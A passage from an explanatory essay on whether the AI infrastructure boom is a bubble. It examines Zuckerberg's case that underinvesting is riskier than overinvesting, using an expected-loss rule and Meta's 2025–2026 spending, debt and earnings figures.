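The 2008 bubble also left behind a lot of useful houses. It did so much harm because banks and other lenders had financed it with borrowed money, and their losses cut off credit to everyone else. So we can't judge how dangerous a bubble is from what it leaves behind.

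The economist and venture capitalist William Janeway makes this distinction better in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012). He asks what speculators are buying and where their money comes from, and argues that bubbles do the most damage when the banking system finances them.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was not very worried about this at first. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in October 2025 that the AI boom might end like the dot-com boom but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies were not financing it with debt.

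That December the Bank of England was more worried. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the large technology companies' own cash flow, mostly as debt. It warned that if AI share prices fell, losses on this lending could increase the risks to the financial system. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

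The Bank's concern looks better founded now. Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow, so they have to use savings or raise money to keep building at this rate. Other risks are CoreWeave's debts, Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI, and long leases, which a company has to keep paying even if its sales fall.

The AI boom is still very different from the 2008 financial crisis. The largest companies have big profits from older businesses, and their shareholders would take the first losses. But when Bezos called AI an industrial bubble "as opposed to" a financial one, the boom relied much less on borrowing than it does now.

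### Nadella's test

Nadella said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be a bubble unless its benefits spread much more evenly. Bezos thinks a boom can be a bubble and still benefit everyone, as the dot-com boom eventually did. But looking at how evenly the benefits spread is a good way to check whether society is gaining, whatever happens to share prices.

Consumers seem to be gaining a lot. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to US users in 2024, many times what the main AI companies earned from it in the country. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But far more people use AI now, so the total may have grown since.

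The gains are uneven between countries. In the second half of 2025, about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones, according to Microsoft's own figures.

The evidence is weakest for the ordinary businesses that Bezos expects to benefit most. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful, and found no significant effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. Today's models can do much more, so that result may no longer hold. But as Jassy said in October 2026, most business software does not use AI yet.

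## Mark Zuckerberg: spending too little is the greater risk

At Stripe Sessions, the payments company's 2025 conference, Zuckerberg said that if AI was a bubble and took longer to build out, that was "not necessarily the end of the world, although it will be expensive". John Collison, Stripe's president, who was interviewing him, added, "For certain people." Zuckerberg agreed that a company spending $65–70 billion a year would like the technology to arrive on time. But he thought the more ambitious forecasts had been more accurate in recent years, according to Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*.

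### The Access interview

That September he gave a fuller version on the Access podcast. He said an AI bubble was "quite possible", and compared AI with railways and the fibre laid for the internet. The people who built them were pursuing something valuable, and in most cases it turned out to be worth more than they had thought. But they took on too much debt, and when the economy weakened or demand fell short for a couple of years, many went out of business, leaving assets that others could buy cheaply.

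Zuckerberg did not think another collapse was inevitable. In excerpts published in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he said that if models keep improving every year and demand keeps growing, "maybe there is no collapse".

On this account, builders fail because they run out of money before demand arrives, even when they are right about the technology. A company that can afford to wait is much safer, and Zuckerberg thinks Meta is one.

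Zuckerberg said misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". If a company plans for superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, to arrive in five years and it arrives in three, the company is "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). It could not catch up quickly by spending more, because data centres take years to build.

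Zuckerberg limited the claim to "a company like Meta", as Molla quotes him in *Zuckerberg*. Meta can pay for data centres out of its advertising profits, but the same bet could ruin a start-up that relies on raising money. Zuckerberg said it was an open question how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising it, which depended partly on economic conditions they could not control.

Two weeks before the interview came out, Zuckerberg told President Trump at a White House dinner that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone caught him apologising to Trump afterwards and saying he hadn't been sure "what number you wanted to go with". Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later clarified the figure was "the total envelope" of its US investment plans, according to Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*.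 It covers data centres, other infrastructure and the cost of running Meta's US business, including new hires, so it is much broader than AI spending.

### When building early is the better bet

Zuckerberg is comparing the costs of two mistakes. If Meta builds early and superintelligence comes late, it loses an amount W. If Meta builds late and superintelligence comes early, it loses L. Call the chance of early arrival p. The expected loss is (1 − p)W from building early and pL from building late, so building early is better when

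p > W / (W + L)

His "couple of hundred billion" gives $200 billion for W. He gave no figure for L, so the values below are invented.

| Loss from building too late (L) | Chance of early arrival needed to justify building early |
| --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 17% |
| $300 billion | 40% |
| $100 billion | 67% |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on L. Someone who puts the chance of early arrival at 25% should build early if L is $1 trillion and wait if it is $300 billion.

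Zuckerberg does not seem certain that superintelligence will arrive early. He told The Information, in an interview Siegler describes, that Meta should "bet and act as if" it would be ready in two to three years, and that he believed "there's a shot at that". This makes sense under the rule, because if L is large enough, a company should prepare for early arrival even when it is unlikely.

### Whether Meta could catch up

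L is very large only if a late company cannot catch up, and Meta has often caught up. At Stripe Sessions, Zuckerberg said he had been late to plenty of things and that Meta was "pretty good" at clawing its way back. His example was Reels, the short-video product Meta launched after TikTok had become popular. By October 2025, Reels was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $50 billion a year.

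Meta also fell behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, according to Goldman (2026), and did not launch Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, until October 2026. Its revenue still grew by about a quarter over the year before that launch. More data centres might not have prevented the delay. Zuckerberg said in the Access interview that Meta already had far more compute per researcher than any other lab, and that he had started a new lab because the old one wasn't on course to reach the frontier.

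Superintelligence could be different, because a company that has it could use it to build the next system. On Access, Zuckerberg described an early version of this, an AI agent that had changed Facebook's algorithm in ways that would get a mid-level engineer promoted. If AI systems start improving themselves much faster than that, a company two years behind might never catch up.

But Li, Meta's finance chief, told analysts in July 2026 that Meta's reach would let it offer valuable AI products whether or not its models were at the frontier, and that having frontier models would open up new markets. If so, L is mostly the profit from those new markets, and Meta would keep its existing business even if it were late.

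### What Meta could do with spare capacity

On 29 October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases (*Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). If he was wrong, he said, Meta would use the extra compute to improve its recommendations and advertising, which were short of it. It could also rent some to other companies, which he said asked for compute almost every week. In the very worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too soon, and would take "some loss and depreciation" while it slowed construction and grew into what it had.

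These options make W smaller than the amount Meta overspends. If Meta spends $200 billion too early but recovers half the value, W is $100 billion. With L at $300 billion, building is then justified if the chance of early arrival is at least 25%, down from 40%.

But Meta would probably need these options in the kind of downturn Zuckerberg described on Access, when advertisers would be cutting their budgets and other AI companies would be trying to rent out their own spare compute.

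Growing into spare capacity also works better for buildings than for chips, which lose value while they sit unused. If Meta bought $100 billion of chips, wrote them off evenly over five years, and left them idle for the first two, it would write off $40 billion before using them. A rival that waited could then buy newer chips, if it could get them.

But Meta can build some capacity early and leave the rest until later. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July, Li said the company was trying to maximise capacity for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 onwards, it would prepare data centres and networks and decide about servers later. Amazon does much the same. This is a cheaper way to prepare for early arrival, but it does not protect Meta against a fall in the value of the servers it is buying now.

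Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, has argued similarly that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, because the infrastructure would be widely useful and last a long time, Kiplinger reports. In the rule's terms, Pichai's reason is that W is small, while Zuckerberg's is mainly that L is large. Unlike Meta, Alphabet already ran a large cloud business that could rent out spare computers, so it had a safer fallback.

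Demand for compute has so far supported Zuckerberg's argument. He said in July 2026 that companies were offering to buy Meta's compute at a "significant premium" over what it had paid. He thought it would be "foolish" to sell all of it, because Meta could earn more by building AI services with it. The offers are good evidence that compute bought early has kept its value, at least during a shortage.

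### Rivals making the same bet

Building late hurts a company mainly because a competitor might build early. Each company that builds early therefore gives the others a reason to do the same, and they can all overbuild even if each is reasoning sensibly.

If Meta is one of four companies building early for a prize that only one can win, and each has an equal chance, building early has only a one-in-four chance of preventing the loss L. An L of $1 trillion then counts as $250 billion in the rule, which raises the chance of early arrival needed to justify building from 17% to 44%.

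Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that the company that was best at each AI capability would get much of the value from it, but he doubted that any one company would be best at all of them. If he is right, several early builders are more likely to earn a return. Being late would also hurt Meta less, since it could still win in some areas.

Companies also push up their own costs by building at the same time. Meta raised its spending forecast in April 2026, mainly because it expected to pay more for components (Meta, 2026), and that part of the increase bought no extra capacity.

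Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more balanced account in December 2025. He said companies risked both "underreacting" and "overextension" because nobody knew when AI's economic value would arrive, and that competition with each other and with authoritarian countries added "a lot of pressure to push things". He said this applied to Anthropic too, which was one of the companies Zuckerberg had said depended on raising money. For such a company, W may include its own survival, so it needs a much higher chance that the value will arrive early before it should build as aggressively as Meta.

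Meta would not bear all of its losses, because its lenders and suppliers could lose money too. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so investors who disagree with him can sell their shares but cannot overrule him.

L also covers only Meta's loss. If Meta is late, much of what it loses goes to whichever company was early, and users still get the technology. The rule might justify the spending to Meta's shareholders, but justifying it to anyone else would require different numbers.

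### Meta's spending and results through 2026

Meta's capital expenditure rose by 80% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue rose by 26%. The latest figures are from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
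| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In January 2026 Meta said its capital expenditure for the year could reach $135 billion. By October its forecast was $135 billion to $145 billion, the top of which is about twice what it spent in 2025.

Meta's debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026. Its cash and marketable securities also rose, from $44.4 billion to $90.3 billion, so in June it could still have repaid everything it had borrowed. But its surplus of cash and securities over debt had shrunk from $15.6 billion to $6.6 billion, and its free cash flow has since turned negative.

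Meta is also seeking outside money. In July it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas, and Gerut reports that Meta plans to create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work. Zuckerberg's contrast between Meta and the start-ups still holds, because Meta could stop building and live off its advertising business. But to keep building at its current rate, it too needs savings or outside money.

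Meta's profits are less secure than they were when he made the contrast. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $13.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down 37% from a year earlier. Without a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, up about 12%, though costs would still have grown faster than revenue. On the day of the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and Meta plans to appeal the order.

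Most of the return on AI so far has come through advertising. Li said in July that changes to Meta's AI models had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. These are large gains for a business of that size. Yet Meta's annual revenue growth was 26% in the third quarter of 2025 and still 26% one year later, after the big increase in spending. Growth might have slowed without AI, since it gets harder to sustain as a company gets larger.

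Meta's newer products are popular but still bring in little money. Daily users of the Meta AI assistant rose 60% after Meta rebuilt it around its Muse Spark model, and by July more than a million businesses were using Meta's AI agents every week. But in the second quarter, Meta's apps earned about $1 billion from sources other than advertising, including WhatsApp messaging fees and subscriptions.

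Investors have wavered on Meta's spending. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", and the shares plunged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A year later the shares rose more than 5% in the hours after the third-quarter results but were down 3% by the next morning. Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, attributed the fall to the spending outlook, though the New Mexico penalty may have contributed.

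Zuckerberg was more confident by then. "Our investments are paying off," he said in the results announcement. He told analysts that he planned to make Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent, ten times more compute-efficient within a year, and that it could be highly profitable within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). If Muse becomes that efficient, people will have to use it ten times as much to keep the same computers busy.
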